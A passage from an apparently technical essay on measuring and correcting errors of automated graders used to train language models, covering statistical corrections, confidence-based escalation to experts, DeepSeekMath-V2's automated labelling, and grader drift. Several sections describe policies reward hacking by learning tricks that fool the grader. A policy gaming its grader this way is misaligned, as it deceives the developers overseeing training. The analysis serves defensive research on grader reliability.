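A random sample does slightly better still, at 7.8 points, because it would contain about 180 bad outputs, close to the best division for this grader. The rule is an approximation for graders with error rates near zero, and this grader's false-accept rate of 20% is too high for it. Lee and colleagues found that the rule shortened intervals in their simulations, but they compared it with an even split.

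### Very small sets

All these intervals rely on approximations that work poorly with a handful of labels. The software package presented in Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. Even with more labels, the tuned weight λ is an uncertain estimate, so the package adjusts it towards a more stable value.

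Arawjo also suggests checking the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's. A judge is worth using at 0.4 or above and is too poor below 0.2. With a large number of scored outputs, the width of the tuned interval is √(1 − squared correlation) times the width from the labels alone, so a squared correlation of 0.4 makes the interval 23% narrower and 0.2 makes it only 11% narrower. The grader in the table has the same error rates for both policies, but its squared correlation is 0.50 for the better policy and 0.22 for the weaker one. A judge that passes this check at one stage of training may therefore not be worth using at another.

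Researchers disagree about the bootstrap, a common method that computes confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses it throughout, but Arawjo warns against it for samples under 100, based on his simulations. His warning is clearly right for rare errors. If a sample of 20 bad outputs contains no false accepts, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap puts the upper limit on the false-accept rate at zero instead of 14%.

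In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) deal with scarce labels by keeping each of the grader's two error rates inside a 75% interval computed from the labels. They estimate these error rates together with the policy's failure rate. The limits make the estimate steadier but add some bias. The average squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when the researchers set separate intervals for outputs that the grader scored with different confidence.

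These ranges are too narrow for deciding whether a grader is safe to use. With no false accepts among 20 bad outputs, the central 75% interval runs from 0.6% to 9.4%, but the 95% upper limit is 14%.

### Labels from a different population

The pass-rate correction is less precise, but it still works when the calibration set and the set the developer wants to measure have different shares of good outputs, provided that the grader's error rates are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference doesn't have this property.

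Suppose the developer has deliberately labelled 100 good and 100 bad outputs. The grader wrongly passes 20 and wrongly fails 10, so it overstates the pass rate on this set by 5 points. Subtracting this from the pass rate of 62% gives 57%, although the true rate is 60%. The pass-rate correction still gives 60%, since a and b haven't changed.

The same thing happens when the policy improves. If 80% of its outputs are now good and the error rates stay at 0.2 and 0.1, the grader passes 76%. Prediction-powered inference with the old random sample subtracts 2 points and gives 74%, while the pass-rate correction gives 80%. The pass-rate correction is therefore more accurate for tracking a training run with old labels, as long as training hasn't changed the error rates.

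That condition often fails even between two ordinary models. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam-style questions, using the language model Mistral Large to judge their answers. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's, a difference that chance could explain. In biology, J was 0.09 for Gemma's and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to the apparently confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

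An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A is right 60% of the time, and the grader passes 20% of its bad outputs and fails 10% of its good ones. Model B is right 65% of the time but has an unfamiliar style, so the grader fails 25% of its good outputs, while still passing 20% of its bad ones. The grader then passes 62% of A's outputs and 56% of B's. Correcting both pass rates with A's error rates gives 60% for A and 51% for B, so B appears nine points worse when it is five points better. The correction widens the six-point gap in pass rates because it divides by J, which is 0.7 here.

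Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, with an interval for the difference. An interval that excludes zero rules out shared error rates, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because the calibration set may be too small to detect the difference. This check also requires labels for both models, so much of the labelling that sharing would have saved still has to be done.

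### From averages to single rewards

A developer who has done all this correctly knows the policy's average accuracy within a few points. That is enough to decide whether to stop a run or to choose between two policies. But training uses the score of each output, and individual scores can be wrong even when the estimate of the average is accurate.

In the example, the grader passes 800 of the 4,000 bad outputs and fails 600 of the 6,000 good ones. Prediction-powered inference shows that the grader's pass rate is 2 points too high, but not which outputs it misgraded. Subtracting 0.02 from every score would correct the average but leave every GRPO advantage unchanged.

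Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply the pass-rate correction to individual rewards. If s is the grader's score, 1 or 0, their backward correction replaces it with

corrected reward = (s − a) / J

An accepted output earns (1 − a)/J and a rejected one earns −a/J. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, these are about 1.14 and −0.29. A good output passes 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so their average rewards are

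good output: 0.9 × 1.14 + 0.1 × (−0.29) = 1

bad output: 0.2 × 1.14 + 0.8 × (−0.29) = 0

These are the same averages a perfect grader would give. But a bad output that the grader wrongly accepts still gets 1.14, more than a perfect grader would give a good one.

Standard GRPO cancels the correction. In the earlier group of eight outputs, the grader accepted three, and each got an advantage of +1.29. With the corrected rewards, the group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.69, so an accepted output gets (1.14 − 0.25)/0.69, which is again +1.29. Cai and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the other outputs in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation.

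Subtracting the group's average still removes *a*, so the correction only multiplies the signal by 1/*J*. This makes the signal stronger relative to the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference copy, but doesn't change the signal's direction. If errors are random, that direction was already right on average.

### The forward correction and appeals

The backward correction needs both error rates, but Cai and colleagues' forward correction needs only the false-reject rate, b. For each output, it takes the update that would make that output more likely and multiplies it by b if the grader accepted the output, or by b − 1 if the grader rejected it. With b = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.1 and −0.9. They average to 0 for good outputs and −0.7, or −J, for bad ones. Training therefore works by making bad outputs less likely, which leaves more probability for good ones.

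Cai and colleagues use an appeals mechanism to estimate b during training. A rule-based checker scores every output, and a random 10% of those it rejects go to TinyV, a small language model trained to catch wrongly rejected answers. Suppose the checker rejects 600 of 1,000 outputs, and TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 rejections sent to it. That implies about 100 of the 600 rejections were wrong, so with 400 outputs accepted, b is estimated at 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. The system averages this estimate with earlier ones to reduce chance variation.

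The estimate is only as accurate as TinyV's verdicts, and it assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Experts could review the rejected answers instead, but one training run with a small model sent 8,255 outputs to TinyV. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 1,400 hours.

Cai and colleagues tested the appeals and the forward correction on six sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy.

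| Policy | Rule-based checker alone | With appeals | With appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The full method scored between 1.4 and 2.4 points higher than the checker alone. Overturning rejections without the correction lowered accuracy for three of the four policies, perhaps because TinyV also accepted some wrong answers.

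The researchers tested the backward correction with errors they added themselves. With random errors (a = 0.1, b = 0.2), it brought accuracy close to that of training without errors. In a harder test, the grader passed 20% of wrong answers and failed either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on their format. Ordinary training lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%.

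It is unclear how much of these gains comes from correcting for errors, because the corrected runs also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which may have helped by itself. The uncorrected run also did surprisingly badly. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic tests, random errors that removed half the signal lowered the score of a similar-sized policy by less than four points. A fairer comparison would remove the division from the uncorrected run as well.

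A poor calibration set affected the backward correction more than the forward correction overall. The backward correction did worse when the researchers overestimated the error rates, because this makes J smaller and the rewards larger and noisier. Underestimating them did little harm. A developer should therefore use the best estimate of a in the formula, and keep the 95% upper limit for deciding whether the grader is good enough to use.

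### Errors that the policy can trigger

Both corrections assume that every bad output has the same chance of passing. Suppose instead that a fifth of the bad outputs use a trick that always fools the grader, and the grader always rejects the rest. The false-accept rate is still 0.2, so a calibration set gives the same error rates as before and the backward correction assigns the same rewards.

| Output | Average corrected reward |
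|---|---|
| Good | 1.00 |
| Bad, with the trick | 1.14 |
| Bad, without the trick | −0.29 |

The policy can learn to produce a kind of bad output that the grader never fails, which therefore earns more reward than honest work. The correction still appears to be working because bad outputs average 0 as a group.

Updating the error rates doesn't help. If the trick spreads until the grader passes 80% of bad outputs, a new calibration set gives a = 0.8 and J = 0.1. The reward is then 2 for acceptance and −8 for rejection. Good outputs still average 1, but outputs that use the trick now get 2 every time.

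Cai and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. If the grader's errors depend on features such as style, their derivation leaves an extra term, the covariance between the errors and the changes that make an output more likely. They recommend combining the correction with a more robust grader or with error rates that vary from output to output. Even a separate error rate for outputs that use the trick would show only that acceptance carries no information, since the grader passes all of them. To score those outputs correctly, the developer needs a check on which the trick doesn't work.

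## When can automated scores take over from the experts?

Correcting an average doesn't fix individual scores, but a developer can choose which of them to use. The grader gives each score a confidence between 0 and 1. The developer keeps the scores whose confidence reaches a threshold and sends the other outputs to an expert. The share of outputs scored without an expert is the grader's coverage. Raising the threshold usually makes the kept scores more accurate but sends more outputs to experts.

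Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turn this into a rule with a guarantee. The developer picks a limit α on disagreement with the experts and a small risk δ, then looks for a threshold λ such that

P(grader disagrees with expert, given confidence ≥ λ) ≤ α

The calibration set is a random sample, so an unlucky one could make a bad threshold look good. The guarantee limits the probability of this to at most δ. If α and δ are both 5%, at least 19 calibration sets in 20 give a threshold that keeps disagreement at or below 5%.

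### From an observed rate to a limit

Suppose experts have labelled 500 outputs, and the grader scored 300 of them with a confidence of 0.80 or more. The grader and the experts disagree on 9 of the 300. The observed rate is 3%, which looks comfortably below a 5% limit. But if the true rate were 5%, nine or fewer disagreements would still turn up about 6.5% of the time, more often than the chosen risk allows. The test therefore uses the highest true rate that the labels can't rule out:

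upper limit = largest R for which P(k or fewer disagreements in n outputs, if the true rate is R) ≥ δ

The threshold of 0.80 fails because 9 disagreements in 300 give a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 5.2%, which is above 5%. It would have passed with 8 disagreements in 300, where the upper limit is 4.8%, or with 18 in 600, where the observed rate is still 3% but the larger sample lowers the upper limit to 4.4%. A threshold needs at least 59 labelled outputs above it to pass, because even with no disagreements in 58, the upper limit is just over 5%.

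### Why the order of tests matters

The developer will want to try other thresholds on the same 500 labels. Each test has up to a 5% chance of approving a bad threshold, so five tests could have up to a 25% chance of approving at least one. Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing, in which the developer lists the thresholds in advance, tests them from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure.

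| Threshold | Outputs above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.85 | 250 | 5 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 9 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.75 | 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The first three thresholds pass and 0.80 fails, so the developer uses 0.85. The grader then scores half of the outputs and the experts score the rest. The threshold of 0.75 would cover 80% of outputs, and its upper limit is below 5%, but the developer cannot use it because the sequence stopped at 0.80.

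Stopping at the first failed test keeps the total risk to at most 5%. The procedure can approve a threshold whose true disagreement rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Trying the thresholds in any order and keeping the best result does not limit the risk in this way.

The Bonferroni correction, a common alternative, divides the risk among the tests. With five thresholds, each test is allowed a risk of 1%, and all five upper limits in the table rise above 5%, so none of the thresholds would pass. Testing them in a planned order allows one to pass, and it covers half of the outputs.

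### Where the confidence comes from

High coverage requires a good measure of confidence, although the guarantee holds without one. If wrong scores have the same confidence as right ones, no threshold separates them, and the developer has to escalate nearly everything.

Jung and colleagues compared several measures of a judge's confidence when it chooses between two chatbot answers. The simplest is to prompt the judge to output its confidence as a number. Another is the probability that the judge assigns to its verdict. A third method samples the judge's reasoning 20 times and measures how much the samples differ in meaning (semantic entropy). Their own method, simulated annotators, prompts the judge five times, each time with five example choices from a different human annotator. It then averages the resulting probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

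In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual rate of agreement with people. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of confidence | Calibration error, GPT-4 | Ranking, GPT-4 | Ranking, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.490 |
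| Probability of the verdict | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.457 |
| 20 samples of reasoning | – | – | 0.572 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.632 |
| Same, with random labels in the examples | 0.113 | 0.705 | – |

Stated confidence is almost useless here. Simulated annotators did best, but when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with coin flips (last row), the method kept most of its advantage for GPT-4. Varying the prompt and averaging the results may therefore matter more than imitating particular people. That would help a developer who has only one expert's labels.

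For graders that give ratings, conformal prediction uses past errors to put an interval around each new rating. In its simplest form, the developer takes n labelled outputs, sorts the gaps between the grader's and the expert's ratings from smallest to largest, and finds the gap q at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of intervals allowed to miss the expert's rating. With 99 labels and α at 10%, q is the 90th smallest gap. If q is 0.8, a new rating of 4 gets an interval from 3.2 to 4.8. The expert's rating will fall inside such intervals at least 90% of the time, as long as the new outputs come from the same source as the labelled ones. A bank with a pass mark of 3 could accept a rating if its whole interval lies on one side of 3 and otherwise send the memo to an expert.

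This simple version gives every output an interval of the same width, so the width can't show which outputs are hard to grade. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine more complex methods, most of which vary the width. With GPT-4o mini rating summaries from 1 to 5, one of the more reliable methods gave intervals averaging 1.15 points for factual consistency but 2.87 for coherence. An interval as wide as the latter covers most of the four-point range, so it rules out few ratings. On four reasoning tasks with about 200 outputs each, the same method's intervals averaged 3.0 to 3.8 points. Another method gave narrower intervals, but on one task they contained the human rating only 69% of the time.

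Sheng and colleagues found that the midpoint of an interval was closer to people's ratings than the judge's original score was, so even wide intervals have some use. But they are not enough to justify handing scoring over from the experts, because the 90% coverage applies to all outputs together. A developer who keeps only the outputs with narrow intervals has no assurance that it holds for them.

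### How much work the grader can take over

Jung and colleagues tested their rule on pairs of summaries and on pairs of chatbot answers. They used 500 labels for calibration, set δ at 10%, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. They aimed for 90% agreement with people on summaries and 85% on chatbot answers.

| How verdicts were accepted | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: runs that met the target | Chat: coverage | Chat: runs that met the target |
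|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of GPT-4's verdicts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4's confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Threshold set by GPT-4's observed rate | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Threshold set by the upper limit, three judges | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

A threshold based on the observed rate missed the target about half the time, because it was the loosest one that looked acceptable, which could be by chance. Using the upper limit fixed this with little change in coverage. The comparison isn't exact because the last row uses a cascade of judges. Mistral-7B judges each pair first, GPT-3.5 judges the pairs Mistral-7B leaves undecided, and GPT-4 judges the rest. Each judge has its own threshold and a third of the total risk δ. On chatbot answers, GPT-4 gave only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts, so the cascade also saved money.

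The pairs the judges left undecided were harder for people too. Human annotators agreed with the majority choice 81.5% of the time on those pairs and 90.2% on the others. A single expert's label is therefore least reliable on escalated outputs, and a developer should plan to have two experts label each one.

Later work makes the guarantee look less dependable. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the procedure with other judges and an 85% target. Simulated annotators should have met the target in 90% of runs. They met it in 90.2% of runs on chatbot answers, but in only 73.6% on summaries and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. With a different cascade of judges, the figure for HH-RLHF was 37.0%.

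Jin and colleagues attribute the shortfall to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with human agreement, but that can't be the whole explanation. In a fixed sequence, every threshold has to pass its own test, so an erratic confidence measure should make the procedure stop early and escalate more, without approving bad thresholds more often. Some of the misses may come from chance variation in the test samples or from details of how the researchers applied the test. To improve the confidence measure, they trained a small neural network on about 3,000 further examples per dataset to give right verdicts higher confidence than wrong ones. This raised the success rate on HH-RLHF from 46.9% to 51.6%, still far below 90%.

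These guarantees cover only a choice between two answers, as *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) also points out. A grader used in training usually has to mark a single output as right or wrong. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a similar rule to that case. Its judge marks answers to factual questions without a reference answer. If the judge's confidence is too low, the system searches the web and asks the judge again with the results in its prompt. If its confidence is then below a second threshold, the judge gives no verdict.

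The second look helped a lot when the error limit was loose. With a limit of 20%, it raised one small judge's coverage on a set of search-engine questions from 7% to 82%. With a limit of 5%, coverage was between 0% and 21% across all combinations of judges, question sets and answering models. The judges had at most 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably cover more. Still, adding a threshold is unlikely to be enough to let a judge do most of the grading at a 5% limit.

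Badshah and colleagues also searched many pairs of thresholds for the one with the highest coverage, but their proof applies only to a pair chosen in advance. With 1,000 labels there can be a million pairs, and after a full Bonferroni correction for that many, even 300 outputs without any disagreement would not be enough to show that the error rate is within a 5% limit. Badshah and colleagues report a corrected version separately. In the main results, the error rate stayed within the limit on average over 100 splits of the data, but an average doesn't show how often a single calibration exceeded it. The verdicts treated as correct came from a 7-billion-parameter model that compared answers with references, so the study measures agreement with another model and involves no experts.

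### Escalation during a training run

These experiments all evaluate finished outputs, but training needs huge numbers of scores immediately. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, escalating 1% of outputs to experts would take them nearly 9,000 hours at ten minutes per output.

GRPO adds a difficulty because it compares outputs within a group. If the grader is confident enough to score 60% of outputs, and its confidence varies independently from one output to the next, it will score every output in a group of eight less than 2% of the time. The developer could leave unscored outputs out of the comparison, but the model would then learn only from the kinds of output the grader can score confidently, and not from the hard cases, where expert judgement is most useful.

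A stronger judge can score some of the outputs that the grader leaves undecided, as in Jung and colleagues' cascade. Experts are better used between rounds of training, when they can label a sample of the undecided outputs and the developer can refit the grader before the next round.

### The handover in DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek's mathematicians provided the first labels for DeepSeekMath-V2's grader by scoring proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. Each round trained the grader first, then trained the policy to write proofs that scored well. The grader's reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematician's. To discourage invented flaws, the researchers later multiplied this reward by a second model's rating of the grader's analysis. On held-out proofs, the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's predicted scores stayed as accurate. However, the second model gave those ratings,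 so the rise partly reflects the grader learning to write analyses that this model rates highly.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and labelling took longer. Shao and colleagues first gave the mathematicians several of the grader's analyses of each proof, so that they could check suspected flaws instead of searching from scratch. Checking was easier than searching for both models and people, which suggested that a model could do the checking too. The automated procedure had four steps.

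1. The grader analyses a proof n times independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, the second model judges m times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score survive this check, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives, the proof gets a 1.
4. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to a mathematician.

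For example, suppose n is 16, k is 2, and five analyses give the proof a 0 while the other eleven find nothing wrong. If the second model confirms three of the five, the label is 0. If it confirms only one, the evidence is inconclusive and the proof goes to step 4. The rule works like a confidence threshold based on repeated sampling, but nobody appears to have set it to meet a stated error limit.

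In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. The researchers' quality checks are the only direct test of the automated labels, and the paper doesn't report the sample size or agreement rate for those checks. It also doesn't report how many proofs the mathematicians scored, so readers can't calculate what share of the labelling the automation saved.

Mathematicians who marked the model's best proofs found complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also credited it with four of six problems, and part of a fifth, from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. For each of these problems, the system refined a pool of proofs until one passed all 64 of its analyses, or for at most 16 rounds. Every problem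 that the mathematicians judged fully solved had a proof that passed all 64.

These marks are the best evidence that the automated grader still agreed with experts after the handover. But only 20 problems were fully solved, and even if the grader agreed with experts on all 20 proofs, its true disagreement rate could still be as high as 14%. These proofs were also the system's most thoroughly checked, and were far from typical of those the grader scored in training.

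The mathematicians worked for DeepSeek, and the paper reports no outside marking of these proofs. On 91 further problems, where the model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's own final grader did the marking. The model was trained to satisfy that grader, so the comparison favours it. The researchers also didn't run the last two rounds with human labels for comparison, so we don't know how much the handover reduced quality, if at all. DeepSeek released the model, so others can test it.

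### Targeted human feedback

A project outside mathematics kept people involved throughout but asked them for far fewer labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, worked with pairs of answers for which people had already recorded a preference. One dataset was HH-RLHF, and the other consisted of summaries of online posts. GPT-4o first chose the better answer in every pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to score both answers in each pair. They then ranked the pairs by

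gap = reward of the answer GPT-4o chose − reward of the other answer

A large positive gap means that GPT-4o's choice fits the pattern of its other choices, so the researchers kept those labels. A strongly negative gap suggests a mistake, so they reversed those labels automatically. People labelled the pairs just above that range, where the reward model's scores gave little support to GPT-4o's choice. The researchers then trained a new reward model, giving the human labels extra weight and leaving out the doubtful automatic ones, and repeated the process.

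With human labels for 6% of the conversations, the reward model agreed with people on 89.6% of new pairs, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o. With human labels for 7% of the summaries, it agreed on 88.0%, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o. Without human labels, agreement was about 75% on both datasets after five rounds of the same process. The method could filter and amplify the information already in GPT-4o's judgments, but could not add to it.

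Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting preferences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with those of a model without this training. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won.

| Preference labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
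| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The second and third rows used the same number of human labels, so choosing the right pairs accounted for most of the difference. The targeted method beat full human labelling. The researchers suggest that it filtered out noise in the human labels, but a language model judged the comparisons, and its choices may simply match those of other language models. The human labels came from ordinary annotators, and specialist work may have fewer easy cases for a general model to label correctly.

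The projects differ widely in how much labelling they saved and in how much they established about the remaining errors.

| Project | Share of labels without people | What is known about the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Badshah and colleagues, 5% limit | 0–21% | Within the limit on average |
| Jung and colleagues, 10% limit | 56% | Within the limit in 91% of runs |
| Xu and colleagues | 93–94% | About 10% disagreement on new pairs, no guarantee |
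| Shao and colleagues, last two rounds | 100% | No published error rate |

The projects with the largest savings gave the weakest guarantees about their errors, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. DeepSeek's complete switch to automatic labels shows that a policy trained on them can become excellent, but a bank can't use that result to predict the error rate of its own grader.

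### When a handover is unsafe

A correctly set threshold limits only the automated scores' disagreement with the experts, and only on outputs like those in the calibration set. Training changes the outputs, so this limit may no longer hold. Replacing the experts with automated scores can also go wrong before the outputs change.

The calibration set can't reveal a flaw that both the expert and the grader miss, because it records the miss as agreement. DeepSeek's procedure has a similar weakness, because it labels a proof correct when repeated analysis finds no real flaw. Repetition works well for flaws that the grader sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 16 independent analyses all miss it is less than 3%. But if the grader never detects that kind of flaw, all 16 will miss it, and the proof becomes a training example that teaches the next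 grader to accept the flaw. More samples from the same model can't fix this, but a different kind of check might, such as code that recomputes a figure.

Confident errors are also dangerous, because a threshold catches only low-confidence mistakes. In Jung and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B tended to assign higher probability to its wrong verdicts than to its right ones. Training makes this worse if the policy finds a feature that reliably produces a confident pass. Experts who see only escalated outputs will miss these cases, so they also need to check a random sample of the scores that weren't escalated. Xu and colleagues did a little of this, asking people about fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, all from the region where the automatic labels seemed safest. That is enough to reveal a badly misunderstood task, but probably not a narrow flaw.

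An overall limit on disagreement can also hide failures on rare outputs. Suppose 280 of the 300 outputs above the threshold are good and 20 are bad, and the grader passes all the good ones and 8 of the bad ones. Its disagreement rate is 2.7%, which is within the 5% limit, but it has accepted 40% of the bad outputs. Before a handover, the developer should therefore set a separate limit on false accepts and test the grader against it on enough bad outputs.

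The same applies to mistakes that are rare but costly. If one memo in 100 conceals a fraud, about three of the 300 labelled outputs will do so, and a grader that misses all three can still meet the limit. To bring the upper limit on the error rate for such memos down to 1%, a bank would need about 300 of them, all graded correctly, and few banks have that many. Until a bank does, any memo with signs of fraud should go to a credit officer, however confident the grader is.

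## Does the grader stay accurate while the model trains?

Error rates measured before training apply to the outputs the policy produces at that point. After a few hundred steps, training has made the bad outputs that the grader rejects rarer and reinforced the bad outputs that it accepts. The grader's error rates can therefore get worse even though nobody has changed the grader.

### A higher pass rate without progress

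The earlier grader has a at 0.2 and b at 0.1. At the start of training, 60% of the model's outputs are good and the grader passes 62%. Later it passes 76%, which the pass-rate correction converts to 80% good outputs, an apparent gain of 20 points. But even with b still at 0.1, a change in a could mean that a different share of outputs is good.

| False-accept rate now | Good outputs, share of all | Good and passed | Bad and passed | Pass rate |
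|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 72% | 4% | 76% |
| 0.55 | 60% | 54% | 22% | 76% |
| 0.62 | 50% | 45% | 31% | 76% |

If *a* has drifted to 0.55, *J* has halved from 0.7 to 0.35, and the policy is right exactly as often as before but has learned to write bad outputs that pass. If *a* has drifted to 0.62, the policy has got worse.

A rise in a doesn't prove that the policy is hacking, though. Suppose 400 of 1,000 outputs are bad at the start and the grader passes 80 of them. Training then turns 300 of the 320 rejected outputs into good ones and leaves the 80 unchanged. The policy is now right 90% of the time, but a has risen from 0.2 to 0.8 because the grader passes 80 of the 100 bad outputs that remain. The share of accepted outputs that are bad is a better warning sign. It falls from 13% to 9% in this example, but rises from 13% to 29% if a drifts to 0.55 while the policy's accuracy stays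 at 60%.

### Measurements of drift

Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to detect. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The same models then graded the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the solver was stronger, the graders accepted slightly more of its right solutions but rejected far fewer of its wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the rejection rate for wrong solutions fell from 0.68 to 0.17, which means that the share of wrong solutions accepted rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

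Zhou and colleagues compared finished models, so these figures don't measure drift within a training run. The same decline may occur as a policy improves during training. The policy also adapts to one particular grader, which could make the decline steeper. A better grader may not help much, since GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for checking strong solvers.

Some evidence does come from measurements made during training. Egashira and colleagues tracked *a* throughout their arithmetic runs. When the grader accepted answers that were close but wrong, *a* had risen to almost 1 by about step 50. The researchers had introduced that flaw deliberately, but graders with unplanned flaws have also become less accurate.

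Process graders score each step of a solution instead of only its final answer. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Cui and colleagues in which a process grader trained beforehand and then left unchanged lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against another process grader and found that rephrasing the policy's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means much of the gain had come from wording. He and colleagues used the policy's own majority vote as the grader in one run, and the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 training steps while the average reward kept rising.

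Direct evidence is missing on whether the graders that most developers would use stay accurate during training. Gupta and Joshi state that nobody has directly measured during reinforcement learning how much tests on a fixed set of outputs understate exploitable false accepts. They call it a hypothesis that graders that compare outputs with a reference answer lose accuracy during training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, similarly finds that researchers report either how well a grader agrees with people or how much it improves a policy, but rarely both for the same grader.

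*PROBE* (2026) trains models to audit whether AI agents follow written policies, and a language-model judge supplies part of the training reward. Two of the paper's authors checked the judge by labelling a sample of its cases by hand. They found violations in 20% of the sample, whereas the judge found violations in 77%. A comparison like this gives the error rates for one set of outputs. A developer would have to repeat it at several points in a run to measure drift.

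*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that grader errors matter less than this suggests because training is robust to erroneous rewards. The paper uses the same reference judges to evaluate the cheap graders and the trained policies, and it acknowledges that this doesn't rule out biases that the graders and judges share as the policy's outputs change.

### Fresh expert labels

The most direct response to drift is to label some of the policy's current outputs. Experts judge a random sample of the outputs that the grader accepted and another of those it rejected. If p is the pass rate, q the share of accepted outputs that are bad and g the share of rejected outputs that are good,

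true pass rate = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)g

This formula doesn't use the old error rates. In the example where a drifted to 0.55, experts would find that about 29% of accepted outputs are bad and 25% of rejected ones are good. The formula then gives 0.76 × 0.71 + 0.24 × 0.25, or 60%. Drift this large is noticeable with few labels. Among 50 accepted outputs, experts would find about 14 bad ones on average, compared with about 3 if the policy had really improved to 80%.

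The developer can also refit the grader to the new labels or, as Moya and colleagues do, use them to correct the training update.

How often to collect labels depends on how fast a policy exploits a flaw once it has found one. In the runs with planted biases, hacking began between step 68 and step 478. Wang and colleagues report that once it had begun, the biased behaviour became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps in all but one run. A developer who collected labels every 200 steps could miss most of that growth. An alarm, such as their agent that reads the training outputs, can prompt an expert check between scheduled ones, but experts who check only after an alarm won't catch problems it fails to detect.

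The closest tests of this approach use automatic answers in place of experts. In the arithmetic experiments, occasional exact grading meant that progress was delayed instead of levelling off. Gupta and Joshi also describe *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), which trained a policy on its own majority votes. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when those problems were chosen carefully, but not when they were chosen at random. Developers still need a random sample to measure drift, so they may have to split the experts' time between random outputs for measuring it and suspicious outputs for correcting it.

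### A second judge outside training

A second language model can grade a sample of outputs every few training steps, more often than experts could. Its grades never contribute to the reward, so training doesn't directly reinforce whatever fools it.

In Scale AI's *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this method to track policies as they trained on the automated medical and science rubrics from *RubricHub*. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, both graded each policy's answers to questions from other benchmarks.

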